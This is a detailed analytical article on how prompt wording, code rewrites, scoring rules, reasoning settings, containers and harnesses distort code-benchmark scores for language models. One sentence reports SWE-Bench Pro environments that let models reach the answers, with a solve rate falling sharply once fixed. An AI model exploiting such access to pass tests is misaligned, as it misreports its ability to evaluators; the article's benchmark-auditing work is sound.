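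*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. Many benchmarks use fixed rules to find the answer in a model's text. One prompt might lead a model to write "B" and another "The correct option is B", and a rule that recognises only the short form would mark the longer answer wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy (on a scale of 0 to 1) across prompts was 0.28 with fixed rules and 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. Average accuracy was also higher with the model judge, which suggests the rules had been rejecting right answers.

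The results for ARC-Challenge don't show how much of the variation on code tasks comes from answer extraction. Output prediction is the most vulnerable to extraction errors, because the scoring program must find a value in the model's text. In function writing, a program must still extract the code from the answer before the tests can run it. Gao and colleagues used a language model for extraction when the usual method failed or gave an ambiguous result, so rigid extraction is a less likely explanation for the instability they found.

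### Typos, synonyms and remembered tasks

*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of altering a prompt: keyboard typos, synonyms and paraphrases. It tested four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each altered prompt, it measured how closely the structure of the resulting code matched that of the code from the original prompt, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

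Typos lowered similarity the most, to about 0.3 once 60% of the characters had changed, though by then a person could hardly read the prompt. Replacing words with synonyms lowered similarity quickly at first and then slowly, to just under 0.5 for two of the models. Gemini's score never fell below 0.6. Paraphrasing produced a similar pattern.

These figures can't be converted into pass rates, because two correct programs can have very different structures. On open-ended tasks, repeated runs of the same unaltered prompt produced outputs with a similarity of only about 0.7.

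The comparison between sets of tasks is more useful for judging validity. Code for old problems from the contest site LeetCode changed least when the prompt changed, even when the prompt had many typos. Code for problems posted in March 2025 changed more, and code for tasks the researchers wrote themselves changed most. Paleyes and colleagues attribute this to contamination, since a model that has seen a problem can recognise it from fragments. The tasks also differed in how open-ended they were, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a stable score across many wordings can be a sign that the model remembers the tasks, so benchmark designers shouldn't treat it as evidence of ability.

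### GitHub issues rewritten as developers' requests

Repository benchmarks use GitHub issues as prompts, but developers usually write much less when they ask a coding agent for help. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) analysed 718 opening requests from recorded sessions between developers and agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a little context such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse. Developers also wrote 87% of the real requests casually, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

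The researchers then had GPT-5.4 rewrite 381 tasks from the two benchmarks to match the real requests, leaving the code and the reference patches unchanged. The solve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and every model did worse. The drop averaged about 9 points for bug fixes and 4 for new features. The ranking changed only in the middle, among models with very close scores, where Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second.

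An earlier project, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned issues into user-style requests but changed several properties at once, whereas Kim and colleagues varied information and style separately. Style had only small effects, which differed between models. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the share of solved tasks by 8 points, but steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system did not measurably help. For new features, explaining the motivation raised the share by as much as 7 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from missing information rather than casual language.

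Kim and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overestimate how well models do in real use. However, shortening a request can turn fair hidden tests into "wide" ones, which check for behaviour missing from the description. The experiment also used only opening requests, whereas a developer in a real session could supply the missing detail in the next message. The 6.4-point drop is therefore the effect of giving a model less information and no follow-up message, and it may be smaller when the developer can reply.

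### How to test with several prompts

The usual remedy is to run every model with several wordings of the prompt. Researchers should first list everything that must stay the same across wordings, such as the required output, the permitted assumptions, the examples and the treatment of errors. They can then write the wordings themselves or have a language model draft them. Using more than one writer helps, since paraphrases from a single model may all sound alike.

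Next, someone who didn't write the formulations should check each one against the list. Automatic similarity scores aren't enough. Paleyes and colleagues report that their paraphrases scored at least 0.95 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, but the same measure gave at least 0.91 to every pair of programs they compared, including programs written from garbled prompts. For a large set, people can check a sample and a language model can check the rest. Kim and colleagues had two annotators judge 100 examples at each stage, used another model to audit all 403 candidate tasks, and removed 22.

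Every model should receive the same prompt wordings, and researchers should read some of the rejected answers for each wording to make sure the scoring rules aren't causing the differences in score.

Suppose models A and B have these pass rates on four prompts:

| Prompt | A (%) | B (%) | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 69 | +1 |
| 2 | 74 | 65 | +9 |
| 3 | 62 | 71 | −9 |
| 4 | 66 | 67 | −1 |
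| Average | 68 | 68 | 0 |

A paper that used only prompt 2 would report that A is nine points better, and one that used only prompt 3 would report the opposite. The models' average scores are equal, but four prompts aren't enough to conclude that the models are equally good. The standard deviation of A's lead is 7.4 points, so the standard error of the average lead is 7.4/√4, or 3.7 points. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about −12 to +12 points.

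The number of prompts needed depends on how much the lead varies between them. Narrowing this interval to three points either way would take about 26 prompts. If the standard deviation were one point, four prompts would give an interval of 1.6 points either way. A sensible approach is to start with a few prompts and add more if the lead changes a lot between them. The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample of the ways people might phrase the request, and a handful of paraphrases from one model may be far from a random sample.

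Which figure to report depends on the claim:

- The average suits a claim about users who phrase the same request in many ways. It should come with the spread, which here is 12 points for A and 6 for B.
- The worst score matters when nobody controls the wording and failures are costly. B is the better choice on this measure, with 65% against 62%.
- The best score suits a team that will choose one prompt and keep it. A leads here, with 74% against 71%.

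The best of several scores is partly luck, so researchers should choose a prompt on one set of tasks and measure the pass rate on another. The best score also tends to rise, and the worst to fall, as researchers try more prompts, so they should try the same number on both models. They should decide which figure to report before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their model.

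### Why averaging can't repair an omission

Averaging scores over several wordings of a prompt doesn't correct an omission they all share. Ten paraphrases of CRUXEval's original prompt would all leave out exceptions, and GPT-5.2 would probably predict only about 15% of exceptions with each. The small spread in scores would make the result look precise, even though none of the prompts allowed an exception as an answer.

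Averaging results from prompts with and without the missing information doesn't help either, so these prompts need separate scores. GPT-5.2 averages 47.7% across the original prompt and the one with the text about exceptions, which isn't a good estimate of its performance on either task.

To find an omission, researchers have to compare the prompt with the scoring rule, as auditors compare a task's description with its tests. This comparison would have revealed the conflict in the experiment by Spiess and colleagues before any model ran.

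## Does the form of the program or of the answer change the result?

Researchers can keep the instructions the same and change either the program the model reads or the required answer format. Neither change should much affect the score of a model that understands the code, so a large drop looks like evidence against construct validity. But the size of the drop also depends on how researchers count the programs and which settings they use. Two studies of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 differ on which model handles rewritten code better.

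### Five rewrites of one function

This Python function adds up a list of prices but counts any price of 10 or less as 1:

```python
def f(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 10:
            total += p
        else:
            total += 1
    return total
```

For the input [4, 12, 30], it returns 1 + 12 + 30 = 43. A semantics-preserving rewrite must still return 43. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used five kinds of rewrite. Three of them need only small changes here:

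| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | `total = 0` | `xKqTbv = 0` |
| Mirroring a comparison | `if p > 10` | `if 10 < p` |
| Swapping branches | `if p > 10`, add `p`; otherwise add 1 | `if not p > 10`, add 1; otherwise add `p` |

Loop conversion turns the `for` loop into a `while` loop, which needs its own counter. Partial unrolling makes the loop stop one item early and handles the last item in a copy of the loop's body. With both changes, the function looks like this:

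```python
def f(prices):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices) - 1:
        p = prices[i]
        if p > 10:
            total += p
        else:
            total += 1
        i += 1
    if i < len(prices):
        p = prices[i]
        if p > 10:
            total += p
        else:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Rewriting a program can easily change its behaviour by accident. The new loop looks up each price by its position, so it would crash if `prices` were a set, which has no positions. If the original loop contained `continue`, an instruction to skip to the next item, the converted loop might skip the line that increases the counter and run forever. Hort et al. (2025), in *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators*, implemented 39 rewrites from four publications, checked them by hand and found that 23 changed what the code does.

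In output prediction, researchers can catch faulty rewrites by running the rewritten program. Spiess and colleagues ran each one on the original input and confirmed that it still gave the original output. This check is less useful in defect detection, where researchers usually keep the original program's label. A faulty rewrite could add a defect to code labelled as sound without changing the output for the input tested.

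A correct rewrite can still make the code harder to trace. The unrolled function above has about twice as many lines as the original and one more variable. Across the 14 models that Spiess and colleagues tested, accuracy fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision, such as a loop check or a branch, to 33.7% on runs with more than 27. A lower score on longer code may therefore reflect extra work rather than reliance on familiar text. Renaming is a cleaner test because it adds no steps, but it also removes the hint that a name like `total` gives any reader.

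### Opposite results for the same two models

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report that Gemini 3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 100% on the original programs to 55.3% after loop conversion and 29.6% after unrolling. Spiess and colleagues found a much smaller loss for Gemini 3 Pro on CRUXEval, from 99.2% to 95.8%. They combined four rewrites: loop conversion, swapped operands, swapped blocks and inserted code that has no effect.

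The benchmarks differ, but Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also tested CRUXEval, so a closer comparison is possible:

| CRUXEval programs | GPT-5.2, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (%) | GPT-5.2, Spiess and colleagues (%) | Gemini 3, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, Spiess and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 99.2 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Renamed variables | 87.0 | 75.8 | 66.2 | 98.4 |
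| Converted loops | 42.2 | – | 29.1 | – |
| Four rewrites combined | – | 76.4 | – | 95.8 |

With renamed variables, GPT-5.2 leads by 21 points in one study and trails by 23 in the other. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska replaced the names with random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`, while Spiess and colleagues used common names from 50 popular Python projects in places where they didn't belong. The results might differ because random strings lower one model's score more and misplaced names lower the other's more.

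However, the studies' scores for Gemini already differ by 22 points on the original programs, before any rewriting. That gap must come from the prompt, the model version, the run settings or the scoring. Surprisingly, the lower score comes from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, whose procedure lets most models retry after a wrong answer.

One possible cause is the time limit, which is five minutes in the current version of their paper but 90 seconds in an earlier version and in the slides from a May talk by Orvalho (2026), *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs*. A model that reasons for too long would fail under either limit, however well it understood the code. Time can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini got every original LiveCodeBench program right.

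### How many programs can be unrolled?

Not every rewrite applies to every program. Unrolling requires a loop, and swapping branches requires an `else` branch. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report the share of distinct programs that a model gets right. If they divided by all 479 LiveCodeBench programs, every program they couldn't unroll would have counted as a failure.

The scores fit this explanation. After unrolling, GPT-5.2 scored 29.0% and Gemini 3 scored 29.6%. Two models from different companies would score almost the same if only about 30% of the programs were eligible and both models got nearly all of those right.

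The earlier version of the paper provides stronger evidence. It reported that unrolling hardly affected some of the older models. The current version reports much lower scores for the same models, although their scores on the original programs changed by less than six points:

| Model | Unrolled programs, earlier version (%) | Unrolled programs, current version (%) | Current score divided by earlier score |
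|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 32.0 | 10.9 | 0.34 |
| GraniteCode | 27.0 | 8.4 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 | 33.0 | 9.4 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 33.0 | 10.4 | 0.32 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 15.2 | 0.32 |

The ratios are all close to 0.3, as they would be if the earlier version divided by the number of unrolled programs and the current version divides by the number in the whole benchmark. On CRUXEval, the same calculation gives ratios of 0.26 to 0.29, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are again close, at 23.0% and 24.4%.

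This inference rests on published scores rather than a count of eligible programs. A harsher method of unrolling could also have lowered all five scores, but it would be unlikely to remove about the same proportion of every model's successes.

The choice of denominator also affects which models look fragile. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that the best models have some of the largest drops, of up to 70 points. If 30% of the programs are eligible and unrolling does no harm, a model that starts at 100% will appear to lose 70 points, and one that starts at 33% will appear to lose 23. The reported losses are 70.4 points for Gemini 3 and 22.3 for CodeGemma, which started at 33.2%. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that stronger models are more fragile.

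### How much of Gemini's fall is real?

A model can only get a rewritten program right if the program can be rewritten that way, so the best score under each rewrite is a minimum for the share of programs eligible for it. GPT-5.2 got 72.4% of the LiveCodeBench programs right after loop conversion, so at least 72.4% had a loop to convert. Gemini got 55.3% right, which is at most 76% (55.3/72.4) of the eligible programs.

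| Rewrite on LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 3 (%) | Gemini's highest possible score on eligible programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled loops | 29.0 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Mirrored comparisons | 81.0 | 76.0 | 94 |
| Swapped branches | 78.3 | 71.4 | 91 |
| Converted loops | 72.4 | 55.3 | 76 |
| Renamed variables | 98.5 | 68.1 | 69 |

The unrolling result is compatible with no loss. With loop conversion, Gemini must have failed on at least 24% of the eligible programs, and with renaming, on at least 31%. Those losses are real within this experiment, but the low score on the original CRUXEval programs makes it unclear whether the rewriting or something in the setup caused them.

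GPT-5.2 did slightly better with renamed variables (98.5%) than with the original code (97.1%). Orvalho's slides nevertheless introduce the subject with a renamed program that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 get wrong. The example is typical of Gemini 3's results in this experiment but not of GPT-5.2's.

However, the true losses on eligible programs could be larger than the table suggests, because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two rewritten variants of each program. If a program counts as solved when the model gets either variant right, a model with an independent 50% chance on each variant would solve 75% of the programs with two variants. This would explain why SemCoder's score rises from 48.0% to 62.4% after renaming, although the earlier version of the paper put it at 49%.

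### Why did GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2?

Spiess and colleagues also kept the programs unchanged but generated ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions. A model that can trace a function should do about as well on these as on the published input, unless the new inputs are harder.

| Model | Published input (%) | New inputs (%) | Functions right on every input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
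| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |

In the last column, a function counts as a failure if the model gets even one prediction wrong. Scores on this measure fall automatically as researchers add inputs, so they aren't comparable between studies that use different numbers of inputs. If GPT-5.2's errors were spread at random, it would get all ten new inputs right for only about 10% of the functions (0.796¹⁰). The actual figure is 56.1%, so its errors are concentrated in certain functions.

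GPT-5.2, a flagship model from December 2025, surprisingly did worse on new inputs than GPT-5 Nano, a small model from August 2025. Nano also scored higher on programs with the four combined rewrites, 87.9% to 76.4%. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a quantized version of GPT-5. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its internal numbers with less precision. They cite research in which it also made models less likely to overfit, or fit their training examples too closely. But they didn't test this explanation, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* lists Nano only as one of three sizes of GPT-5.

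The settings offer a simpler explanation. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings because developers often leave them unchanged. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.2*, lists "none" as the default reasoning effort. According to Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, all models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort and don't support "none". That includes GPT-5 Nano. The experiment therefore seems to have compared a small model that reasoned before answering with a large one that didn't.

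The prompt made this worse for GPT-5.2. CRUXEval's instructions forbid extra information, so the model couldn't work through the program in its visible reply either. For this setting, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2* instead recommends asking the model to think or outline its steps first. The guide also recommends starting with "none" when replacing GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, and with medium effort when replacing the reasoning model o3.

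In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, switching off reasoning lowered three models' scores on longer programs by 33 to 55 percentage points, so a 17-point deficit on short functions is not surprising. But the reasoning setting doesn't explain how GPT-5.2 got 99.1% on the published inputs, since it presumably didn't reason about those either.

Contamination could explain that score. OpenAI lists GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, more than a year after CRUXEval appeared, so the benchmark could easily have been in its training data. With the prompt about exceptions and types, GPT-5.2 scored barely higher on the published inputs than on the new ones (76.0%), which is also consistent with the model having memorized the original text.

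Harder inputs are unlikely to be the main cause. Spiess and colleagues mention that altered inputs may be longer, which could make them harder, but Nano and Gemini did about as well on them as on the published inputs, and so did GPT-5.2 with the changed prompt.

Most plausibly, GPT-5.2 can predict 76% to 80% of these outputs without reasoning, and memorization raised its score on the published versions. To test this, researchers could run GPT-5.2 at medium effort on the new inputs, where it should overtake Nano or come close. They could also run it with reasoning effort set to "none" on functions written after August 2025, where it should score well below 99% even with the original prompt. If quantization were the cause, Nano should keep its lead when both models use the same effort.

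Nano's results show that rewriting can still hurt a model that reasons. It lost 9 points on the rewritten programs but almost nothing on the new inputs. If it had been relying on memorized answers, the new inputs should have hurt it too, so the rewritten code itself probably caused its errors.

### Misleading comments

A comment is a note in a program that the computer ignores. Suppose we add the comment "prices are never above 10" to the function above. The function still returns 43 for [4, 12, 30], but a model that relied on the comment might count every price as 1 and answer 3. Unlike renaming a variable, adding this comment introduces false information.

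CodeCrash, a 2025 benchmark by Man Ho Lam and others, tests models with misleading comments as well as with changes to the code. Reasoning models were less affected by misleading comments than other models, both in CodeCrash and in TREAT, a comparison of 26 models by Gao and colleagues. A plausible reason is that a model that traces the code step by step may detect that the comment is wrong.

Reasoning doesn't seem to give the same protection against ordinary rewrites. Spiess and colleagues tested several pairs of models in which one had received extra training to reason. In one pair, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.9% on the original CRUXEval programs, and the version DeepSeek trained to reason scored 66.1%. On the rewritten programs, the ordinary version lost 3.3 points and the reasoning version lost 4.5.

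Whether a model should ignore comments is also debatable. In output prediction, the code alone determines the answer, so following a false comment is an error. In repository repair, the comment may describe what the code was supposed to do, and a conflict between the two may be the bug. A low score with misleading comments is therefore good evidence that a model relies on comments, but weaker evidence that it would do badly in ordinary projects, where most comments are meant to help.

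### How scoring programs find the answer

In output prediction, the model usually must put its answer between two tags so that a program can find it. Spiess and colleagues extracted the predicted value with fixed rules and compared it with the true output using a tool that evaluates Python expressions. Evaluating the expressions avoids penalising a model for writing 'abc' in single rather than double quotation marks. Such a tool may also accept an answer like 4 + 6 when the output is 10, even though the prompt forbids unsimplified expressions.

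Some models added explanations or extra examples after their answer. To avoid penalising them, the researchers accepted a reply if any of its answers for the given input was correct. This seems fair, but it would also reward a model that gave several different answers. For a function that returns only True or False, a reply that included both would always pass.

Exceptions were harder to score. The researchers first looked for the exact name or message of the exception, but they found correct replies that had neither, such as one that explained in plain words why the code would crash. They added a few phrases to accept as correct for each of four common types of exception.

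The strictness of the scoring rule can change the result a lot. With the prompt that covered both exceptions and types, GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 81.3% of cases and predicted some exception in 91.1%. Both figures come from the same replies, so the 9.8-point difference is due entirely to what counts as correct. The higher figure is relevant to a developer who only wants to know whether the code will crash, and the lower one to a developer who has to write code to handle the exception.

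The scoring of infinite loops is less convincing. The benchmark recorded a "TimeoutError" if a program ran for more than five seconds, but Python doesn't raise an exception because a loop never ends. With the original prompt, models had no way of knowing this label. Every prediction the researchers accepted for these 36 cases contained the word "infinite". Gemini got credit for 63.9% of the cases and GPT-5.2 for none. As with the other exceptions under this prompt, that result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.2 could recognise an infinite loop.

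### Formats for editing code

In repository repair, a model can give its answer by rewriting one or more whole files or by writing a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. Rewriting a long file takes many tokens and risks accidental changes. A patch is shorter, but it may fail to apply if the model misquotes the surrounding lines.

When a model puts code inside JSON, it must also write a backslash before every double quotation mark in the code, because JSON uses those marks to show where text starts and ends. It must replace each line break with `\n`. A single missing backslash can make the whole reply unreadable to the software, even if the program is correct.

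OpenAI's GPT-5 models can send plain text to a tool instead of JSON. GPT-5.2's patch tool works this way, and OpenAI reports that giving the tool its own named function reduced patch failures by 35%. The reduction is relative, so a failure rate of 10% would fall to 6.5%. It doesn't measure how many more tasks the model solved, since the software reports failed edits to the model, which can try again. The figure is therefore better evidence that the interface affects how reliably a model edits files than that it affects the final score.

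Developers can instead force a model to follow a format. OpenAI's interface accepts a formal grammar that limits what the model can send to a tool, so the model can't leave out a required bracket. This prevents such formatting errors, but the value inside the brackets can still be wrong.

Giving every model the same edit format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on specific tools, so a harness that uses its patch format may disadvantage a competitor, and one that uses an unfamiliar format may disadvantage GPT-5.2. In either case, some of the difference in pass rate would come from practice with the format rather than skill at repairing code.

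### Controls for rewriting experiments

The most important control is to compare scores on the same programs. Suppose 150 of a benchmark's 479 programs have a loop that can be unrolled, and a model gets 145 of the unrolled versions right. Its score is 96.7% on the eligible programs but 30.3% if divided by the whole benchmark. Researchers should compare the 96.7% with the model's score on the original versions of those 150 programs, not with its score on all 479. Programs with loops may be harder than programs without them, and in a comparison with the full benchmark, that difference would look like an effect of unrolling.

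If a program has several variants, researchers should either average the results or require a correct answer on every variant. Accepting a correct answer on any one variant gives the model more chances on the rewritten program than on the original.

Comparing the totals isn't enough, because gains and losses can cancel out. In the earlier version of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's paper, Qwen2.5-Coder got 62% of the LiveCodeBench programs right before renaming and 62% after. But it got 82.9% of them right in at least one version, so it gained about a fifth of the programs after renaming and must have lost a similar number.

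Spiess and colleagues tested their results with McNemar's test, which uses only the programs whose result changed. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the rewrite has no systematic effect, b and c should be about equal. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 original programs right and 150 of the rewritten ones:

| Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Net loss | Chance of a difference this large with no real effect |
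|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | about 0.2% |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | about 28% |

In the top row, the rewrite almost certainly hurt performance. The bottom row is compatible with no overall effect, but the model's answers are very unstable. By this test, Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 99.2% to 95.8% was statistically significant, while its fall to 98.4% after renaming wasn't.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some results would change even if the programs were not rewritten. *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* (2025) planted faults in 670 Java and 637 Python programs and asked nine models to find them. After semantics-preserving rewrites, the models could no longer find the same fault in 78% of the faulty programs. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how often the models would miss a fault they had already found if they were given the unchanged program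 again. If that happened in 20% of cases, rewriting would account for much of the 78%, but if it happened in 60%, rewriting would account for far less.

Rewriting tools can also make unintended changes. Many convert a program into a tree of its parts and then print it back as code, which can remove comments and change the spacing. Researchers can check for this by running the original program through the same tool with the rewrite switched off. Any drop in score from this step comes from the printing.

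### Measuring format errors separately

Researchers can measure format errors by giving a model the correct value and asking it only to return that value in the required form. For repair tasks, they can describe the finished change exactly and ask the model to write it as a patch. Any failure is then a format error, because the model was given the answer.

Even small rates of formatting errors can affect a ranking. Suppose two models each find the right answer to 80% of the tasks. If one loses 6% of its right answers to formatting and the other loses 1%, they will score 75.2% and 79.2%. A reader would probably take that four-point gap as a difference in ability.

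This baseline probably underestimates the problem, because a model may make more formatting errors when the answer is long or the task is difficult. Researchers therefore still need to check rejected answers from the real test.

It helps to run each model in both a common edit format and the one its developer recommends. If a model leads only in its own format, the result supports using the model with that format, but not the claim that the model is better at fixing code.

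## How much do run settings, the machine and chance change a score?

A model can predict a program's output from a prompt alone, but to repair a project it usually needs a computer where it can install packages, run tests and edit files, sometimes for hours. The computer's memory, processors, software and network connection affect which tasks the model can finish, as do the time limit and the harness. If two models run under different conditions, those differences may account for part of the gap between their scores, which weakens internal validity. Scores also vary by chance, because a model rarely solves exactly the same tasks in two runs.

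### Why the environment is part of the test

Researchers usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated system with its own files, software, and limits on memory and processor use. Small omissions in a container can change a score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its containers lacked a package called procps, and Anthropic's harness Claude Code crashed without it. The Chinese company Z.ai added the package, made other repairs to the containers, and reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

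Containers can also fail to run. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Some environments have also given models access to the answers. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) corrected this in SWE-Bench Pro for *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

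### Six resource settings for one model

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, isolates the effect of memory and processor limits. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that container errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. The benchmark's designers recommend an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

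Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness under six settings, from the strict maximum to no limit at all. It gives the most detail about three of them:

| Limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors (%) | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8 | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1 | Just under 2 points higher, within chance (p = 0.40) |
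| None | 0.5 | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount mainly removed spurious failures. The score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have given a wrong answer anyway. Increasing resources further cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from an infrastructure error had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise would still need another explanation.

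Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits let the model use strategies that strict limits rule out. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which exceeds a strict memory limit before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which works under either limit.

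Removing spurious failures makes a score more accurate. Allowing more resource-intensive strategies changes the construct, because the test no longer measures how well an agent works with limited resources. Both versions of the test can be useful, but their scores aren't comparable.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of these tasks ten times each, and raising the memory fivefold increased the score by 1.54 points. It replicated the main finding on several Claude models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

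Anthropic recommends setting two amounts of resources for each task, one that the container is guaranteed and a higher one at which the system kills it. It suggests choosing the higher amount so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. This is sensible, but a p-value of 0.40 doesn't prove that tripling the resources had no effect, because a real gain of 2 points would be hard to detect with 89 tasks. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

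### How Terminal-Bench sets its limits now

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, ran the calibration. The tasks first ran with far more resources than they needed, and the team then chose lower settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

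Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit that limit. The team hadn't switched on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens. The team's calibration largely removed one artificial limit, but the output limit still affects some models more than others.

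The new version also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, leaving 66. Version numbers now show how to treat old results. If the first number changes, models must be run again. If the second changes, saved results only need regrading, and if the third changes, the scores still hold. A score is hard to interpret without a version number, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 21.1% on the harder 3.0.

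### Errors of level and errors of rank

Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%), although its designers had reviewed the tasks and looked for exploits before release. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. In 12, something outside the task, such as a package or a web page, had changed. In 8, the resource limits or the container could prevent a valid solution from finishing. Some tasks had more than one defect.

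The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026), came out in May. Buchanan and colleagues compared the two versions using 19 agents, and scores rose by up to 12 points. Based on the paper's pass rates for individual tasks, the repairs raised the average score by about 4.2 points, and five tasks account for 3.4 of these. One of the five requires a program that works in both C and Python, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after a repair to the tests.

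Some repairs lowered the pass rate. In a typesetting task, a broken container had left the tests without a correct answer to compare against, so wrong answers passed. Fixing the container reduced the pass rate from 53.3% to 36.7%.

The ranking hardly changed between the versions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means they are identical. If there were no ties, that correlation implies a typical move of about 1.6 places, and no agent moved more than three.

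The audit therefore found large errors in the agents' scores but only small errors in their ranking. The repairs could change a score by 12 points, but most claims that one agent is better than another still held. The repairs affected most agents fairly similarly, roughly multiplying the old score by 1.04 and adding 2.1 points.

However, a high correlation across agents of very different ability is weak evidence about how agents with similar scores will rank. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than this pattern predicts and rose three places. The two weakest agents lost points, probably because most of the repaired tasks were still too hard for them.

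### What happens when only the harness changes

Some apparent harness effects come from the environment. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. Z.ai's repairs to the containers raised the same model's score by nearly as much. If the lower-scoring harness was Claude Code, software missing from the containers could explain most of the gap.

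The time limit can also change a score. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the repaired tasks in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and in Terminus-2, a basic harness that any model can use. Codex scored about 20 points higher. More than half of all failed attempts at the normal limit had run out of time. When they allowed up to 32 times the usual time, most of the gap disappeared, and for GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was mainly speed, which matters to a waiting user but doesn't show that the harness lets the model solve more tasks.

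Even when the environment and time limit are fair, a difference between two harnesses may be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared each change of harness with an unchanged rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result for a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original harness.

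On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared every pair of harnesses on four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could exclude a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although Claude Code gives the model long instructions and many tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives it just a command line.

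There were exceptions in both directions, so the better harness depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses, apparently because it doesn't continue a reply that reaches the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs.

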